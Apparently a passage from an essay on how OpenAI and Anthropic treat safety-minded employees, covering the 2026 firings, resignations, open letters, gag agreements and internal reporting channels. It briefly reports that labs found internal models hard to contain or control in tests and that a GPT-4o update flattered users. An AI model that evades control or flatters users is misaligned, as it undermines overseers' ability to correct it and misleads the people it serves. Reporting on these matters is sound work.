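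| A board-level memo that someone shared | Nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them | What the memo was and whether it played a part |

OpenAI replied the next day that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published the specific violations. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the reason about METR in person and that he never got it in writing.

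The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers wrote that nobody had faced such an investigation before and that the policies were "being developed in real time". A dated copy of the policies would do much to settle this, and OpenAI could publish one without discussing any individual.

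Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three employees "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't identify an objection that management wanted to suppress, and most of the conduct in dispute was contact with outsiders. The three also wrote that, until the week of their dismissal, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. This is the best testimony that OpenAI used to listen, because it comes from people who had reason to be bitter.

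The letter makes a stronger case that staff weren't told about a change. If OpenAI had started forbidding contact with outsiders that it used to accept, its employees found out when three colleagues were fired. The researchers asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, a cautious employee may well stop talking to auditors, even if the firings were justified.

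They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI didn't end the work, since METR joined November's pilot of embedded assessments, but the pilot's limits make the fear of restrictions look more reasonable.

### An earlier dismissal and a memo to the board

Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

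Aschenbrenner's account is more specific than anything in the 2026 letter. He says he wrote a memo about the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of getting another warning. Mowshowitz sets out this account in *OpenAI #8* and says his harsh conclusions hold only if it is true. OpenAI told the New York Times in 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

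If he is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking an objection to the people who oversee management. He specifies the objection, who received it and the penalty, so his is the clearest allegation of retaliation among these cases. But nobody else has publicly confirmed what he was told.

Even if OpenAI enforced its rules evenly, it might dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers, because they handle more secrets than most employees and talk to more outsiders. The five dismissals therefore don't establish that the company singles out critics. Establishing that would require knowing how OpenAI treats leaks by people who praise it.

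### Two resignations that were about more than consultation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He blames the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants.

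Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. Altman had earlier defended the method by arguing that people find a model's flaws sooner when they can use it. That worked tolerably well for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but it would be a dangerous way to discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

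Robinson repeated in an interview with NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). None of his criticisms quoted by news outlets describes managers overruling him or failing to ask his opinion. But they cast doubt on reforms that only add approvals, because a reviewer with a veto still needs time to read the evidence, and a company that launches every few weeks may not allow that time.

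Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

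Coxon also argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build AI this powerful. In his view, nobody had asked the public. Anthropic couldn't meet that objection just by consulting all its employees.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was giving his own view. He kept his job after writing this, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming opinions in public, but weaker evidence that the company acts on them.

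In February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week, including Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who warned that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped the departures because several of those leaving had ethical concerns, but noted that their exact reasons varied. Sharma left about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two events were connected.

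### Worried employees who haven't left

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

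OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe. Six days later Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases.

This does not show that either company failed to consult its staff. Debate about whether to release a model is healthy, and the employees may have been telling their managers the same thing for months. The pause could mean that Amodei listened to them or that he had reached the same conclusion from the same test results. It would be more worrying if a company released one of these models soon afterwards without explaining what had changed, because that would probably mean it had overruled the doubters.

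### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The three dismissed researchers released their letter the same day and urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is easier to do from inside the company. Hubinger had given another reason to stay a month earlier, when he wrote that Anthropic was doing its best on a problem it hadn't solved.

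The disagreement depends largely on how much influence safety staff have, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, which suggests that the people who ran the tests had some influence. But a company can take away a person's influence without dismissing them. After OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work, a former senior employee described him as the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

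The effect of leaving also depends on the person's job. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a person who builds models, but when a safety tester leaves, it loses a person who checks them, and outside auditors may lose their best contact. Bengio's advice seems stronger for safety-minded engineers who train models than for the people who test them. The exception is a tester whose findings never change anything, because that person's presence may mainly reassure customers and regulators.

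### What employees can do short of leaving

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation or a concern about how staff are carrying out the framework. That is broader than Anthropic's channel, which is for breaches. OpenAI also told Axios that it has an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline can get a warning to someone senior, but it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a launch. Neither company is known to publish how many reports it receives or how many lead to a change.

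Open letters have a better public record, partly because a hotline's failures stay hidden. In 2018, Google staff signed one that got the company to give up Project Maven. The largest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

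Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the request, and both companies endorsed it publicly, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). It was hardly a revolt at either company, though some news coverage, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made it sound like one. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued against this way of thinking on the same day, although his chief scientist had signed. Staff find it much easier to sign a request to the government than to demand that their employer give up a product.

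Former employees can also go to regulators. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes a 2025 letter in which a group of them joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. They also faced other pressure, so it's unclear how much credit the former employees deserve for the concessions.

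### The week when OpenAI's staff got their way

The November 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft had far more effect than anything else employees have done. According to Fortune (2025), the letter and pressure from investors got Altman reinstated.

The threat worked because almost everyone signed, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the board's decision had put that deal in doubt. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman and others for the money, but the letter doesn't show who signed for which reason.

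A protest over a loosened safety rule would probably lack all of these advantages. Colleagues would disagree about the rule, investors might prefer the looser version, and a rival company might have the same looser rule. I suspect the employees' power will shrink anyway, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less to fear from losing them. *Pacing the Frontier* notes that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

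The three dismissed researchers ended their letter by reminding OpenAI that it "is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023. Employees also threatened to resign en masse then, but there was no mass threat this time.

### The "right to warn" and the gag agreements

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also said he had been disagreeing with the leadership, so his complaint was that they had heard and overruled him.

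Leike's frankness was unusual. The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose his shares. Altman apologised after the report. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

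Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. According to the text carried by VentureBeat, they asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
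3. Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed to its hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee.

Companies have moved furthest on the first request. OpenAI dropped its agreements, and Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The second request is partly met. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and protects some reports to the authorities, but it doesn't require a channel to an independent organisation. Progress on the third request is hard to judge from outside, and the dismissals of October 2026 made it harder.

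Nobody has accepted the last request in full, which is understandable because an employee who decides alone that the internal channels have failed could publish details that help hackers or a competitor. But under the present rules, a safety researcher who gives confidential evidence to the press takes a large personal risk, even if the warning turns out to be right.

### Why these accounts are a skewed sample

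People who lost an argument are probably overrepresented in public accounts from staff, and even they can't speak for each other. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't give every departing safety researcher's reasons for leaving OpenAI, but he suspected that many shared his view that the company wasn't ready for the AI it was building.

Confidentiality removes the most useful details. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter gave few examples of what they had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed this at the time. According to Obsolete, Miles Brundage, another researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons for leaving. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a vague account leaves out something serious or there was nothing more to tell.

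An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares has a reason to keep quiet, so a public warning from them is stronger evidence than praise. The warning may still be wrong, and critics may be angry or starting a rival organisation. The company often can't respond fully, because employment law and fairness to the people involved limit what it can publish about a dismissal. OpenAI may have refused to list the three researchers' violations for this reason, or because the violations were minor.

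There appears to be no public survey that asks a representative group of current lab staff whether managers consult them, or what happens when they object. Such a survey would help more than another resignation letter. The two expert surveys about risk management included some people from industry, but asked which practices they favoured rather than whether they were consulted. *Pacing the Frontier* counts only the people who agreed with a statement, so it can't show how many colleagues disagreed or felt unable to sign.

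The EU's Code of Practice suggests anonymous staff surveys as a sign of a healthy culture. A company that ran one could ask separately whether staff had been told, consulted, overruled or punished, and publish the totals. The product policy team's answers would be especially interesting, since its members write most of the everyday rules and few have spoken publicly.
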